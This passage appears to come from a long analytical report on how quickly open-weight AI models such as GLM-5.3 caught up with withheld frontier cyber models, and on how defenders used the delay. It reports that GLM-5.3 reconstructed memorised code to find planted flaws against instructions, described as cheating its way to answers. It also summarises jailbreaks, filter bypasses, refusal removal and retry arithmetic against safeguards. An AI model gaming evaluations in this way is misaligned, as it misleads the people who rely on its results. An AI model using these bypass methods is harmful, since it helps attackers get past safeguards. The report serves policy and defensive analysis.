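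CAISI's assessment of 17 September gives Anthropic's conclusion some independent support. The agency called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far and, according to Reuters, estimated that it was about four months behind the leading US systems. Four months before the release of the weights was late April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both new.

The security company Irregular found a larger gap. It gave GLM-5.3 13 scenarios modelled on real incidents that required it to choose a route into a network, carry out steps that depended on one another and recover from failed attempts. The model completed three of them at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Closed models had completed nine of ten and 12 of 12 scenarios in their own tests, according to Qazinform's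 *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*, but the scenarios were not identical. The model that completed nine of ten was GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, so the comparison is better evidence of the gap to the newest models than of the gap to Mythos Preview.

Irregular's other finding casts some doubt on tests of how well models discover flaws. It planted flaws in well-known open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs it examined, code that the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to the answer. The model repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when Irregular told it not to. A model that can reproduce the original program can find a planted flaw by comparing the two versions. This method doesn't help with flaws that were already in the original, which are the kind defenders most want to find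 first.

Irregular has seen closed models use memorised code too, so this does not show that GLM-5.3's scores are inflated more than theirs. Memorisation affects exploit-building less directly, because ExploitBench gives the model the fix rather than asking it to find the flaw. Published exploits for the same flaws could still have helped any of the models.

By November an open-weight model performed almost as well as a newer restricted one, at least in tests by one company, Vals. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reports that a DeepSeek model completed an average of 73% of the tasks in two simulated attacks on company networks. Daybreak, OpenAI's most advanced cyber model, which only trusted partners can use, completed 81%. In one simulation the attacker started from a public website, and in the other it had to break into one company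 to reach another. The Geek does not name the DeepSeek version, which makes this result hard to compare with the others.

### Why the measured lags differ

Published estimates of the lag range from about four to seven months.

| Source | Open-weight model | What it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
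| CAISI, several cyber tests | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| CAISI, September assessment | GLM-5.3 | Leading US systems | About 4 months |
| Fasano and colleagues, ExploitBench | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview | 4.7 months, from the dates above |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | Best closed models | 6 to 7 months |

The last figure comes from *Open-weight models* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines the results of many tests into one index. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives another estimate in this range, from a spring study in which Lyptus Research used 291 tasks and worked with ten security professionals. It found open models about 5.7 months behind. None of these measurements supports what Srinivas Mukkamala, head of the security company Securin, told SC Media: "What's frontier this month is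 open-weight in a few weeks."

Much of the spread in these estimates comes from the choice of tasks. AISI used the same model and methods throughout, but its estimate rose from four months on short tasks to nearly seven on a long attack. An index that averages over many tasks can also give a longer lag than ExploitBench, because GLM-5.3 is better at some kinds of work than at others. Epoch AI's estimate of the cyber lag is also longer than its estimate of the general lag, which in May it put at an average of four months since January.

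The results also depend on which models GLM-5.3 is compared with. Fasano and colleagues compared it with one model from April, while CAISI and Epoch AI compared it with the best closed models over time. Counting Epoch AI's six to seven months back from late August gives a date between late January and late February, before Mythos Preview was public. On that reading, Epoch AI's result conflicts with Anthropic's, since GLM-5.3 would match only the best models of the winter. Counting back from 16 October, when Epoch AI published its figure, gives a date between mid-March and mid-April, which is late enough to include Mythos Preview.

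Choosing a starting date is difficult because Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release, so a comparison of only generally available models would have to leave it out. GLM-5.3's weights came out just over four months after GPT-5.5 and less than two months after GPT-5.6, the first OpenAI model on general release to beat Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. A lag measured from the day Anthropic finished training Mythos Preview would be longer than one measured from its announcement.

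The first Glasswing partners had access to Claude Mythos Preview about 4.7 months before a comparable model followed. The organisations that joined in June had less than three months, even if they could use Mythos Preview from the first day.

Testing methods can bias the measured gap in either direction. The LessWrong post *how far behind are open models* compares public and private benchmarks and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. One likely reason is that developers can train for tests they can see. Similarly, GLM-5.2 did much worse than Opus 4.6 on a private software test that CAISI wrote, although Z.ai had presented the model as stronger than Opus 4.7. The LessWrong post also warns that outside companies sometimes host open models badly, which would make the gap look too large. CAISI avoided this problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and first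 reproducing some of Z.ai's published scores. AISI thinks its set-up slightly underestimated the open models.

Even an accurate lag in months does not show how much weaker the follower is, because that also depends on how fast models are improving. Lyptus found that the length of task the best models could complete, measured in human working time, had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, open models that lagged by 5.7 months would handle tasks half as long. If the doubling time fell to four months and the lag stayed the same, they would handle tasks only a little over a third as long. Progress may well have sped up. AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026, and Help Net Security reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted.

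### Did the followers copy the leaders?

How far withholding slows rivals down depends on how much they rely on distillation, and the public evidence on that is mostly circumstantial.

In the most specific allegation, researchers at Graphistry, which makes software for investigating cyberattacks, suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. Z.ai did not respond to Axios. GPT-5.5 had been available for less than eight weeks when GLM-5.2 came out, so any copying from it would have had to be quick, which is possible in the later stages of training. However, similar behaviour in two models doesn't prove that one learned from the other.

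The Decoder raises distillation as a possible explanation for Kimi K3's weakness at exploits. Distillation could have this effect because public versions of American models block much exploit work, so a developer who trains a model on their answers would get coding skill and general knowledge but few worked examples of attacks. Kimi K3's results fit this explanation, but they fit equally well with a developer that didn't train much on exploits.

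GLM-5.3 seems to have become better at building exploits through practice. Z.ai told Axios that it had trained the model on cyber tasks in controlled environments. In an announcement quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), it also said that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains came from post-training, the further training a model receives after it has learned to predict text. The score on ExploitBench rose from under 25% to 54.4% in about two months. Practice suits exploit-building because a computer can check whether an exploit works and reward the model when it does, so the model doesn't need a stronger one to imitate.

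Z.ai's account does not rule out distillation, because training on another model's answers usually happens in post-training too. By August, Z.ai could have used answers from GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 or Fable, a public Anthropic model that SC Media describes as "Mythos-tier" with strict limits on cyber work. Mythos Preview would have been much harder to copy, because few people outside the partner organisations could use it. Z.ai still came close to Mythos Preview's score on exploits within five months. Withholding the model may have slowed Z.ai somewhat, but most of the defenders' head start probably came from their early access rather than from denying rivals the model's outputs.

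## Which kinds of release end the head start, and for which attackers?

Z.ai put GLM-5.3's weights on the download site Hugging Face on 28 August 2026, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3: offene Gewichte, 217 GB Minimum*. From that day, anyone who could run the model had a tool for building exploits that was about as good as Mythos Preview. Some attackers may have had one months earlier, and others lacked the hardware and had to wait longer. The head start therefore has a different length against different attackers. Let $r_{ik}$ be the first time that attackers of kind $k$ can use model $i$ for a given task. The head start against them is

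$$H_k = \min_i r_{ik}$$

For open weights, $r_{ik}$ is the release date plus the time attackers need to find hardware. For a guarded release, it is the date attackers get past the filters, if they ever do. For a state that trains its own model, it is the date the model is ready, even if nobody outside the government knows about it.

In the earlier example of three developers, C released first, at month 5.5. Suppose C publishes open weights, and small-time attackers can't use the model until someone hosts it for them at month 7. Suppose also that some government has had a comparable model of its own since month 3. A's restraint then gives defenders 3 months against the government, 5.5 against well-equipped criminals and 7 against the small-time attackers.

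### States, organised criminals and opportunists

The head start depends on how an attacker can get hold of a model. Skill is a poor basis for sorting attackers. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study of real attackers' use of AI over a year, challenges the assumption that technical sophistication shows how dangerous an attacker is.

| Attacker | If a rival gives vetted access | If a rival makes a guarded release | If a rival publishes open weights |
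|---|---|---|---|
| State that can build or steal a model | Another target for theft | Outputs to distil, though the developer may notice | Little if it has its own model, otherwise one it can use in secret |
| Organised criminals | Nothing, unless they get in through a vetted user | Some help whenever they get past the filters | A comparable model as soon as they rent hardware |
| Opportunists | Nothing | Whatever the filters allow or a published bypass unlocks | A comparable model once someone hosts it for them |

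A government that builds such a model for its intelligence services has good reason to keep it secret, so defenders may never learn when their head start against that government ended, or whether they had one. A public release only shows the latest date the head start could have ended. Any state could download GLM-5.3 on 28 August, so for building exploits, the head start against states was at most 4.7 months. It was shorter if a state had by then trained its own model, stolen one, or obtained GLM-5.3 while Z.ai was still testing it.

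Companies' announcements provide little evidence about which releases end the head start. The Chinese company 360 Security Technology presented Tulongfeng, a system of cooperating AI agents that its founder called "China's version of Mythos". SC Media's report of the remark includes no test results.

If a state already had a comparable model on 7 April, withholding Mythos Preview gained defenders no time against that state. Early access still helped defenders, because the state could no longer use a flaw once they had repaired it, but a general release would have given them the same access.

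Organised criminals usually can't train a leading model, but they can rent computers, buy stolen accounts and pay skilled people. Open weights help them most. Kumari reports a test in which Anthropic gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of the model, public information about two known flaws, one of them a recent one in Chrome. Flash combined them into a working exploit in eight hours for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention. The researchers involved knew what to ask for, but a criminal group can hire people with that knowledge.

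An opportunist has neither the staff nor the hardware. KIberblick puts the minimum for running the full GLM-5.3 at 217 GB of memory, far more than a gaming PC's graphics card has. Middlemen could remove that obstacle. Shortly after GLM-5.2 came out, Saxe predicted in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that a black market in access to open models would emerge, like those for malware and stolen passwords. The prediction is plausible because a middleman needs only one set of machines to serve many customers.

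### What Fable 5's filters stop

Anthropic made its own guarded release, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June 2026, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave to selected defenders, with fewer safeguards. If Fable 5's filters had failed completely, Anthropic would have ended the head start well before Z.ai did.

Smaller AI systems called classifiers check users' requests to Fable 5 and its answers. When they flag a request about hacking, they block the answer and pass the request to Claude Opus 4.8, which cannot carry out the most dangerous tasks, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. The user sees a message about the switch. *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* adds that customers can choose to have the request refused instead, and that Anthropic keeps business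 customers' data for 30 days to help deal with malicious use.

Anthropic sorts cyber requests by how much they favour attackers. Its filters are meant to stop all work on ransomware and other malware. They also block exploit-building and penetration testing, in which professionals attack a system with its owner's permission, until the company has better ways to check who is asking. They allow repairing known flaws and analysing logs. Anthropic set the filters to block many harmless requests because a filter that stops only clearly harmful ones would miss more of the doubtful cases.

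Anthropic wants to block searches for software flaws that other widely available models can't easily find, and to allow the rest. It proposes to judge a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, by the same standard. Its example is Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell before then would have been serious, but today it would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. By the same reasoning, a jailbreak of Fable 5 that yields browser exploits became less serious once anyone could download GLM-5.3.

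The filters appear strong. Before the launch, the US government, AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to break them. Anthropic said that by 12 June none had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Axios noted that less than three months before the launch, the company had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for such a model.

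The US government imposed its June export controls after learning that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tried could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags ordinary programming work more often. The company had a strong interest in getting the controls lifted, but it reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also says that making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

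An imperfect filter is much more effective when the developer can also monitor users. Suppose a filter misses one harmful request in a hundred, and the misses are independent. Someone who can try a hundred times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. If the developer closes an account after five attempts, the chance falls to about 5%. That limits an opportunist with one account, but a criminal group with 20 stolen accounts still gets a hundred attempts and a 63% chance. Even then, one answer is seldom enough to carry out an attack.

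Other companies' filters are weaker. Far.ai, a non-profit that tests AI safeguards, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two rival models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. A rival's release with filters can therefore end the head start for attackers who know a jailbreak. The developer can later block the jailbreak and cut off their access to the model, but they keep the exploits they have already built. For anyone who could get past OpenAI's filters, the head start in building exploits would have ended in July with GPT-5.6, over a month before GLM-5.3's weights came out.

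### Why open weights are different

A developer that publishes weights gives up monitoring, account bans and recall, and users can retrain the model to drop its refusals. AISI calls the result "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Altered copies of GLM-5.3 appeared within days of its release. Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers also weakened the model's refusals, and that it could still do most of its normal work.

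Attackers hardly needed an altered copy. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Irregular tested the version Z.ai published after two weeks of extra safety work, and Pogorelec reports that the model refused none of the 13 attack scenarios. GLM-5.2 had also refused none of the offensive tasks set by SaferAI, a non-profit, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the test.

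Bypass rates can exaggerate the danger, because a model may appear to comply without giving any real help. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) sent 225 attacks to an older Claude model, and an AI judge scored 40% of them as successful. One of the researchers then read those answers and found no usable harmful content in any of them. For GPT-4o, the same check confirmed harmful answers to 45.8% of attacks. This is a reason to distrust the exact percentages for GLM-5.3, but not the general finding, because GLM-5.3 also completed three of Irregular's attacks and built working exploits.

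Open weights also help defenders no developer has vetted. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot adapt that fast. Papadatos has the stronger argument where repairs are slow, but once attackers have GLM-5.3, a defender with no other access to a strong model is still better off having it too.

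### Finding flaws, building exploits and running attacks

Attackers need help with different stages of an attack, so a rival's model that is comparable for just one stage ends the head start for only some of them. Someone who attacks machines without a published repair installed already knows where the flaw is and mainly needs an exploit. A state that wants to enter a well-maintained network unnoticed needs flaws nobody else has found. An opportunist needs a model that can run the whole attack, because they can't fill in missing steps by hand.

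Open models caught up first at finding flaws, or at least some kinds of flaws. In Semgrep's test on missing access checks, the open model GLM-5.2 scored slightly higher than the best Claude model. It cost about $0.17 per flaw found, roughly an eighth of what leading models cost. Semgrep co-founder Drew Dennison told SC Media that a cheap model run ten times can beat an expensive one run once. That works for finding flaws if someone can check the results cheaply, and a state or a criminal group can pay for the checking.

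Semgrep sells software for finding flaws, so its emphasis on the software around the model suits its business. But it had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, and Dennison's caveat that no open model came close at building exploits is more credible because it makes Semgrep's own headline result less impressive. The caveat was soon out of date, though, because GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up with Mythos Preview on exploits by the end of August.

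Open models probably took longer to catch up with closed ones on long attacks than on exploits. In the three scenarios it completed, GLM-5.3 started from a compromised application, reached internal services, worked across several machines and repaired its own scripts when they failed. Irregular had seen the same progression in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3, though GLM-5.3 may have been better than GPT-5.2. By November, a DeepSeek model had come close to OpenAI's restricted Daybreak in two simulated network attacks, so the head start on long attacks may not have lasted much longer.

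An opportunist who could run GLM-5.3 in September therefore had a model that built exploits well but was unreliable at carrying out attacks. A criminal group with people who could do the steps the model couldn't do reliably had less reason to wait.

### How much does the surrounding software supply?

Withholding a strong model would gain defenders little time if a weaker model with better software could do the same work. Riegler and colleagues argue that the ability to attack belongs to the whole system: the model, the software that directs it and the way someone tests it. They conclude that restricting access to a model is necessary but not sufficient.

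They wrote a C program of about 550 lines and planted nine flaws in it, each of a different type, along with safe code that looked suspicious. They then searched it with several copies of a 1.2-billion-parameter model, nearly 600 times smaller than the base of GLM-5.3. The surrounding software looked for known dangerous patterns, assigned the copies different roles, ran the program on inputs prepared by hand, and detected memory errors. The full system found all nine flaws in about four minutes on a laptop.

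The researchers then removed the pattern search, the prepared inputs and a step that corrected the labels. On its own, the model triggered none of the nine flaws in the running program. It pointed to two of the nine faulty lines and named the right type of flaw for only one. Some of the inputs it proposed were placeholder text.

The gap between nine and zero shows that a model can get credit in a test for work that other software did. It is weaker evidence that a small model can replace Mythos. Conventional tools found seven of the nine flaws, and the only one credited to the model duplicated a finding from elsewhere in the system. Riegler and colleagues had also tuned the system to these nine flaws over five versions, and they admit that the result doesn't generalise. They never varied the size of the model, so they don't claim that the system matters more than the model.

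They also cite better evidence for their argument, another group's project called AgentFlow, which automatically searches for better ways to organise AI agents. Using an open-weight model, it found ten previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser, all confirmed by the vendor. Two allowed an escape from the browser's sandbox. The search used 192 graphics chips for a week. Lambert guessed that running Mythos costs about $100 per chip per day. At that price, the search would cost roughly $134,000, which a state or a successful ransomware gang could afford but an opportunist could not.

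Changing the model had large effects in other tests that kept the software the same. In ExploitBench's standard set-up, for instance, Mythos Preview was far ahead of every other model in May. On Semgrep's simpler task, the software mattered more than the model. Semgrep's own software raised Opus 4.8's score to 53%, at least 16 points above any Claude model without it. That difference was far bigger than the one between the best Claude model and GLM-5.2. Good software seems able to make up for a weaker model in finding common flaws, but there is much less evidence that it can do so in building difficult exploits.

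Riegler and colleagues largely accept the objection that restrictions still give defenders time. They agree that withholding a model delays particular exploits against particular products, but argue that the general class of ability has already spread. They cite GPT-5.5's similar scores on AISI's tests, AgentFlow, and the US government's reversal of its export controls within three weeks. Only AgentFlow shows what someone can do without a developer's permission. GPT-5.5 was a guarded release, so its scores matter to attackers only as far as they can get past OpenAI's filters, and the reversal shows that one policy was short-lived. Their concession is also larger than it sounds, because defenders repair particular products, and delaying exploits against those products gives them the time they need to do it.

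Another objection is that building good software around a model takes expertise, so restricting the model still holds back the typical attacker. Riegler and colleagues accept this but reply that restrictions are aimed at states and organised criminals, who have the expertise, and that anyone can use such software once someone publishes it. The reply is convincing for states but less so for the many opportunists, against whom defenders keep their head start until someone has put both the model and the software into a form opportunists can use.

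The importance of surrounding software also gives a developer a reason to withhold a model. A developer can measure only what its own testers get the model to do, and someone with better software may later get it to do more. Riegler and colleagues accept that restricting access is a sensible precaution against this, especially for open weights, because the developer can't do anything about abilities others discover after release.

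## What did defenders do with the time?

Defenders found flaws much faster than they repaired them. Around the time Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, on 28 August 2026, Anthropic's models had found 26,153 possible flaws in open-source software, and maintainers had repaired at most 421. The large companies in Project Glasswing probably did better with their own products, but Anthropic's report on their work gives no total for repairs.

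### Flaws found and flaws repaired

In that report, dated 22 May, Anthropic said that Project Glasswing's roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their software. That figure counts only discoveries, but there are a few examples of repairs, and Mozilla's is the clearest. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity, but Anthropic doesn't say how many were repaired.

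The record is fuller for open-source software, where Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws that Mythos Preview and its other models have found. The Decoder (2026) reported the counts for May, and *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) recorded those for late August.

| | 22 May | Late August | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
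| Confirmed by outside security firms | 1,726 | – | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,500 | 5,087 |
| Repaired by maintainers | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Installed on users' machines | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |

The late August figures are the least certain. Anthropic also publishes a ledger of individual findings, and Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, found only 202 repaired flaws in it when the dashboard total was 421. Anthropic usually waits about 45 days after a repair to publish the details, which may explain part of the difference. The November figures are also harder to interpret because Anthropic stopped counting many earlier reports that turned out to be duplicates, as its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains.

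Even so, it is fairly clear that repairs did not speed up. Maintainers repaired about 3.4 flaws a day between May and 26 August, when Anthropic updated the dashboard, and about 3.1 a day from then until 2 November. In the later period, Anthropic's models added more than 170 possible flaws a day.

Many of those possible flaws will turn out to be minor or not flaws at all. The outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but that share includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl, received five findings from Mythos and confirmed one. The fairest measure of progress by May is therefore the share of serious flaws reported by Anthropic that maintainers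 had fixed, which was 75 of 530, or 14%.

In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched, that there was "something fishy" about the data, and that Anthropic was asking people to take its word. The ledger partly addresses the last complaint. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from the details of the flaw, so that outsiders can later check that the company had those details when it published the code. The hashes don't show how many machines are safer.

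Nobody has a count of installed repairs, and Anthropic warns that a released repair may not be widely installed. The share installed probably varies a lot by product. Firefox users routinely get new versions, so most of Mozilla's 271 repairs should have reached them before September. Mythos Preview also found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library in billions of devices, that would have let an attacker forge the certificates websites use to prove their identity. The maintainers repaired it, but each device's manufacturer has to pass the repair on, and some never will.

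### Where repairs slow down

The first delay comes from checking the findings. By November, the six security firms that Anthropic hired to do this had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 findings. When Anthropic skips this step, at a maintainer's request or to save time, the maintainer has to do the checking. Of the 5,087 reports sent by November, 3,225 had gone out without an outside check. In June, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to clear its backlog at its pace until then. The backlog has since grown from about 21,000 unreported findings to about 33,000.

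The maintainers are often volunteers, and several asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to repair. A maintainer with one such report could have finished within the 4.7 months (about 20 weeks) before GLM-5.3's weights came out, but someone repairing a dozen, one at a time, would have needed 24 weeks. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. The free use could help projects find and repair flaws, but it didn't give them more people to review the results.

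Companies that repair their own code move faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a scanning tool for business customers, they used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. The tool ran on Claude Opus 4.7, which was already publicly available. Some of those flaws may have been trivial, but the number suggests that having staff and control over the code mattered at least as much as access to the strongest model.

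Testing also delays patches. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cybersecurity policy in the Obama White House, told AFP in Khaleej Times' *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026) that most businesses used to test a patch exhaustively because they would accept no risk of breaking anything. Daniel thinks they no longer have time for this. If a patch has a 1% chance of causing a fault and an attack could cost $50 million, installing the patch early may be the smaller risk.

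Some defenders didn't install repairs that were already available. Plex, which makes home media server software, released a repair for a chain of four flaws in early August. Someone published a description of the flaws on 16 October, and about a day later attackers were installing cryptocurrency miners on servers whose owners had not updated, according to *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* (2026) by the security company Hacktron. Hacktron doesn't connect the flaws with Project Glasswing, but the case shows that a repair can arrive before a head start ends and still not protect people who fail to install it.

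Most organisations never had early access. Project Glasswing had only about 200 members, even after it added more power, water and healthcare organisations in June. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools. Organisations outside the project could benefit indirectly when a partner such as Microsoft fixed software they used, but they had to search their custom-built software for flaws with weaker public models or not search it at all.

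### How a repair can expose users

Because of the patch gap, defenders who find and repair many flaws also give attackers many hints about flaws in software that hasn't been updated yet. Users who update at once are safer, but those who don't may be worse off than if nobody had repaired the flaws.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment at Epoch AI that measured how cheaply an open-weight model can produce such exploits. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 only the information that was public when each of six successive Firefox versions came out, between 17 September and 26 October, and let it work for up to 48 hours. For every version, it produced a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. No provider's safeguards intervened,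 but the researchers had presented the task as a security exercise.

The researchers meant the set-up to resemble an unskilled attacker with limited money. The resemblance is only partly convincing, because the whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, though that includes trial runs and a realistic offline environment that a real attacker might not need. The six successes are also not fully independent, because the attacks on the most recent versions all relied on the same second flaw, which wasn't public. Mozilla repaired it on 27 October after the researchers reported it. A similar effort against Google's Chrome, also costing around $100,000, failed. The researchers don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe from better prompts or stronger open models.

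Firefox and Chrome now both release updates every week. If every repair went out with the next weekly release, it would be public for an average of three and a half days before users could get it. GLM-5.3 needed two days at most, so weekly releases leave less time for an attack but don't remove the danger. Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep repairs private until they are ready to ship. This will help less with closed-source programs if models get better at reconstructing source code from the finished program. Anthropic has shown that Mythos can do this with Windows, but Epoch AI hasn't tested whether open models can.

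The problem predates GLM-5.3. On 17 August, eleven days before the model's weights came out, the programming platform GitLab released a patch for a flaw that let outsiders delete stored code. The security company Field Effect (2026) writes that researchers used the patch to reproduce the flaw within minutes and that attack attempts followed within days. Daniel says criminals used to need two to four months to turn a disclosed flaw into a packaged attack tool, and now need hours or days.

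### Black October

People in the security industry called a run of serious disclosures in the second half of October "Black October". Hacktron reviewed five of them in early November.

| Affected software | Repair | Known attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PHP, the language behind many websites | 21 October | Attempts from 17 October; attackers took control of 24 firewalls |
| Brotli, a Google library that unpacks compressed data | 21 October | The US agency CISA lists it as exploited; few public details |
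| Plex Media Server | Early August | Cryptocurrency miners and other malware from 17 October |
| GitLab (a new flaw) | 21 October | None publicly reported |
| Certificates from the company eMudhra | Chrome blocked the weak keys on 17 October | None confirmed |

The PHP flaws caused the most alarm, since around 70% of websites reportedly use the language. Sundararajan writes in *Black October* that two groups found them with AI. The security company Calif used OpenAI's models through OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, and Google's security subsidiary Wiz used in-house models. Someone had suggested such an attack was possible as early as 2004, but researchers couldn't get one to work. A third group found the same issue in one night by asking a leading model to "find bad vulnerabilities in PHP", according to a post by Dan Lorenc quoted in *The Hackening* (2026) on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog. The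 group had a valuable hint because it already knew that something was coming in PHP, but a criminal who heard the same rumour could have made the same request.

The maintainers planned to release the fix on 21 October, but details got out more than six hours early. Several websites, including the Internet Archive, went offline. The US National Security Agency told anyone who couldn't update promptly to consider doing the same. CNews' *Positive Technologies представила ноябрьский дайджест трендовых уязвимостей* (2026) reports that Cloudflare counted tens of thousands of attack attempts within 45 minutes of disclosure and hundreds of thousands within two hours.

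Successful attacks were much rarer. An exploit for these flaws has to fit the particular machine, so one that works on the first target usually fails on the next. Wiz had seen no fully successful attack in its own data when Hacktron wrote. The main systems confirmed compromised were Palo Alto Networks firewalls, whose management pages run on PHP. The security company Dream Research found that one campaign had taken over 24 of them in four countries.

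AI's part in the defence is well documented. It found the flaws, and the Internet Archive's founder, Brewster Kahle, wrote that staff had used Claude to repair their older versions of PHP and local models to simulate attacks on the repaired versions. There is less evidence that attackers used AI. Dream Research saw signs of AI-assisted tools on the attackers' server but has no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit. Amazon's decoy machines recorded an attempt on 17 October, four days before the disclosure, but Amazon doesn't know how the attacker got the details.

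Nothing in Hacktron's account links these attacks to GLM-5.3. Hacktron's own test is evidence against a link, at least for PHP, because closed frontier models adapted the exploit to a new target in hours and the open models it tried did not. Other events counted as part of Black October can't be a result of GLM-5.3's release, because they began earlier. Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* (2026) mentions a compromise of the backup program AOMEI Backupper that ran from April to July.

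The PHP flaws were still there nearly eight weeks after the GLM-5.3 weights came out, in software that much of the internet depends on. The episode also provides rare data on how fast people install an urgent repair. Wiz found that the number of exposed machines fell by about 67% in the first week, but nearly half of the organisations affected at the start still had at least one vulnerable machine. Few repairs get this much publicity, so most are probably installed more slowly.

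Old versions and hidden copies account for some of the rest. In one survey, 46.1% of the PHP websites that revealed their version ran one that PHP no longer supports. PHP published source code fixes for three of these versions but, as GitLab's *PHP2Shell* (2026) notes, made no official release. On 28 October, the Dutch cybersecurity agency was still investigating 354 of the 757 products it was tracking because they might contain the flaws.

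According to UNN's *Cybersecurity experts sound the alarm over a new era of AI-powered hacking* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, no longer thought it possible to fix all the bugs, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, wrote that there would not be enough time to patch critical infrastructure. Sundararajan points out that AI companies can profit from these fears by selling protection. Daniel also expects a chaotic period, but says attackers have historically exploited only 5% or 6% of known flaws and that he sees no sign of that share rising.

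### Would open weights in April have been "fine"?

At the start of October, before any of this, Nathan Lambert had argued that the warnings about Mythos Preview were wrong. GLM-5.3 had reached the same level, its weights had been public for over a month, and little had visibly changed. He thought the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos Preview itself had been released with open weights in April. In his view, attacks would have increased, but this would have accelerated existing trends rather than created a new kind of danger.

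On 30 October, Lambert (2026) returned to the claim in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* and quoted the warnings he had in mind. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. Anthropic had written that the fallout "could be severe" if such abilities spread. Lambert considers both warnings exaggerated. He finds Mowshowitz's prediction of "chaos" more reasonable, though he thinks the chaos has so far been confined to the people who run large digital products.

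Lambert still largely stands by his argument, but he is nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" is the right word. He now expects the software industry to be forced into expensive changes in how it handles software, and he gives more credit to those who predicted a period of instability. He also stresses how many things must go right for an attacker. Epoch AI's exploit, for example, works only if someone gets Firefox users to visit the page. A suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance had just been reported, but he gives it little weight because that industry has always had large thefts.

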